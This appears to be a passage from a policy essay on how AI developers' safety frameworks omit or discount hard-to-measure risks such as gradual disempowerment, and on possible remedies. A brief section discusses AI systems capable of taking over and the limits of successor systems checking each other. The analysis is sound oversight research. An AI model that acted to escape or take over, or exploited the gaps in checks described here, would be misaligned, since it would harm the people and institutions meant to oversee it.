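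Most of the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed have since changed. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical estimates even for unknown risks. Anthropic's August 2026 report moves towards this by treating risk from unlisted pathways as a separate part of the total, but it gives no number for that part.

#### Gaps in practice and gaps in knowledge

Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems of AI risk management into three groups: problems on which researchers have no consensus, problems that established methods fit badly, and problems that people know how to address but have not addressed well. They put the neglect of deployment settings and of how people interact with AI in the last group, so developers could start working on it now.

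Established methods are poorly suited to some problems, including events without precedent. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, which may favour the most publicised incidents, and they contain nothing that has yet to happen. Lists of possible risks can help, but they can also seem complete when they are not. Many harms also emerge only after other businesses have built a model into their products, when the developer has already finished its main assessment. It is fairer to blame companies for not studying how people use their models than for lacking a method that nobody has invented.

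### The case for the companies

No company can study every conceivable harm, so a short list of priorities is reasonable, but it is not an estimate of the total risk. A town might sensibly spend its whole flood budget on the river and nothing on the sea wall, but it should not then report that the sea is harmless. Priorities also don't have to depend on what can be measured. Anthropic chooses its own mainly by likelihood and potential damage, and it could rate automated research even after its best tests had stopped being informative.

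Another defence is that a threshold nobody can test invites arbitrary decisions. OpenAI has good reason not to promise to stop at a point it could not recognise. However, a company without a good test can still estimate and monitor the risk, as the European code requires. Leaving a risk out is also a judgement and can be just as arbitrary, but others cannot challenge it because the company does not have to write it down.

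Companies also reply that other teams and policies deal with the remaining risks. Google says this explicitly about its framework, and adds that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter safeguards than the framework requires. OpenAI similarly argues that persuasion needs a response from society. Mowshowitz agrees, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The defence works if the other team can delay a release, or at least get the question reopened. None of the companies' entries in the table includes such a guarantee. There may be no other team to deal with harms that build up across many companies. Google writes that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

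The best evidence for the defence is that uncertainty has sometimes made companies more cautious. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in August 2026 as its doubts grew. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards that summer partly because of "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But both companies were already tracking these risks and had at least some tests for them, which is not true of a hazard such as gradual disempowerment.

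### Omission, discounting and systematic discounting

Critics tend to combine three claims that need different evidence. Omission means leaving a hazard out of the argument. Discounting means giving it less weight than the evidence warrants. Systematic discounting means regularly doing this because the hazard is hard to measure.

There is strong evidence that companies leave some harms out of their frameworks. OpenAI's framework has no category for gradual disempowerment or value drift, and the framework scores show that companies seldom explain such gaps. But leaving a harm out does not always mean discounting it. California's legislators left slow harms out of SB 53 without suggesting that those harms were unlikely.

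To show that a safety case discounts what it cannot measure, a critic has to find a conclusion that covers more than the hazards the case lists. Google's rule for accepting a model's risk comes close, although it applies only to significant and severe risks. Anthropic's 2025 statements about persuasion are clearer evidence, because the company promised a conclusion about all substantial risks but set persuasion aside as poorly understood. Its August 2026 claim that its threat modelling was sufficient is a milder example, because it gave some reasons and rated the risk from unlisted pathways separately. Nobody knows the true risk in any of these cases, so a critic cannot calculate the size of the discount and can show only that the company gave too little reason for its confidence.

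Systematic discounting is much harder to establish. Gradual disempowerment is hard to measure, but it is also slow, often lawful and spread across many companies, and any of these features might explain why developers leave it out. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask experts to rate 40 hazards for likelihood, severity, speed and ease of measurement, without showing them any company's list. They could then check whether, among hazards rated equally likely, severe and fast, companies more often left out those that were hard to measure. Stelling and colleagues' scores cannot answer this question because they measure how well companies document their choices, not how large the excluded risks are.

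The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the industry as a whole tends to discount what it cannot measure. OpenAI's measurability criterion, Cohere's exclusions and Anthropic's earlier treatment of persuasion support this claim, while Anthropic's rating of automated research, DeepMind's decision to add manipulation and the European rules count against it. OpenAI's framework is the clearest case of discounting, but its criterion determines only how much protection a risk gets, and OpenAI's staff may privately think the risk is serious.

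### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish, for each hazard they considered and left out, which criterion it failed, who made the decision and what would change it. OpenAI, for example, could at least say which risks it excluded only because they lacked a mature evaluation. Readers could then distinguish a risk that the company thinks is small from one it does not know how to test. This would not reveal hazards that nobody had thought of, and companies might fall back on stock phrases. But it would make it harder for companies to omit a risk without anyone having decided to.

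Expert estimates would go further because they could put a range on the unexamined share. If a panel's estimates of s ran from 0.2 to 0.9, the developer would have to report a total risk between about one and five times its examined risk. Experts rarely get feedback on predictions about unprecedented events, so the numbers might be little better than guesses. Publishing the whole range would at least show how much the experts disagreed. A developer could also use robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that Ziosi and colleagues mention as largely untested for frontier AI. Planners compare how each option would turn out in many possible futures, without first agreeing on the most likely one. For example, a limited release that customers could easily reverse might be tolerable at any value of s, while a full release might be tolerable only if s were high.

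Early-warning indicators would replace some of the guesswork with observation. For gradual disempowerment, they might include how often officials reject AI recommendations, or how well an office copes without AI. Companies have little practice at this kind of monitoring. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on tracking changes outside their models that affect risk, such as the abilities of attackers. People also need to agree in advance how to respond to an indicator, or they may spend years debating what it means while it worsens. Because slow harms may never produce an incident, indicators for them would have to come from regular surveys and audits.

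#### Broader safety cases

Habli and colleagues propose a broader safety case called the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded). An argument about the model supports an argument about the system and setting in which people use the model, and both support a wider ethical argument. The ethical argument covers the system's benefits, the harm it might do, its effect on human autonomy, and whether all of these are fairly distributed. For example, a developer would have to show that no group bears the system's risks without benefiting from it, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

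Habli and colleagues treat autonomy partly as a safety matter, because people who cannot exercise their own judgement cannot oversee an AI system effectively. This gives human influence a place in the argument even if nobody can express it as a capability of the model. They also attach a separate confidence argument to the list of hazards, in which the developer explains how people generated, reviewed and updated the list. The claim that the list is complete would then have its own evidence and reviewers.

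Ethical principles are hard to turn into requirements that someone can check, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for doing so. In one of their examples, the designers of a wildfire-detecting satellite could require it to identify 95 per cent of the active fires it observes in the area of interest, and to locate each within 200 metres. There is no comparable figure for how much independence a country's citizens should keep. The approach also suits a particular system in a particular setting better than a general-purpose model with millions of uses.

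Specialists disagree about how much any safety case could achieve for the most advanced AI. A developer can already make a reasonable argument about some kinds of misuse, because it can pay experts to attack its safeguards and then fix the weaknesses they find. Nobody can learn from repeated failures this way if the system is capable of taking over. Optimists hope to establish trust in an early AI system and then have each system check its successor. Even if each of ten such checks were 98 per cent reliable and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 82 per cent of the time. A hazard that nobody had asked the first system to consider might also go unnoticed in every later check. Sceptics add that a company unable to write a convincing case would probably carry on anyway if its competitors did.

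#### A body responsible for society-wide risks

A broader safety case would still be one developer's argument about its own system. But assessing harms that arise across an economy requires combining information from many developers, employers and public agencies. Ziosi and colleagues assign the problem of risk that accumulates across the industry to developers, evaluators, standards bodies and international organisations. If nobody is in overall charge, each may reasonably expect another to do the work.

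A public body could collect developers' lists of excluded risks, commission expert estimates, run the surveys and audits, and publish its own view of the total. Developers would give it forecasts of what their next models will be able to do, and agencies would report how much they rely on AI. The body would need the authority to demand missing information, enough staff to understand the reports, and some way to affect decisions, such as a right to have a regulator reconsider a planned release.

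Such a body could not measure human influence much better than anyone else can, and governments that benefit from replacing officials with AI might not welcome its findings. Developers might also use it as an excuse to stop thinking about society-wide harm. To prevent this, lawmakers could require each developer to respond to the body's latest findings in its own safety case, even when no test of the developer's model could confirm or refute them.
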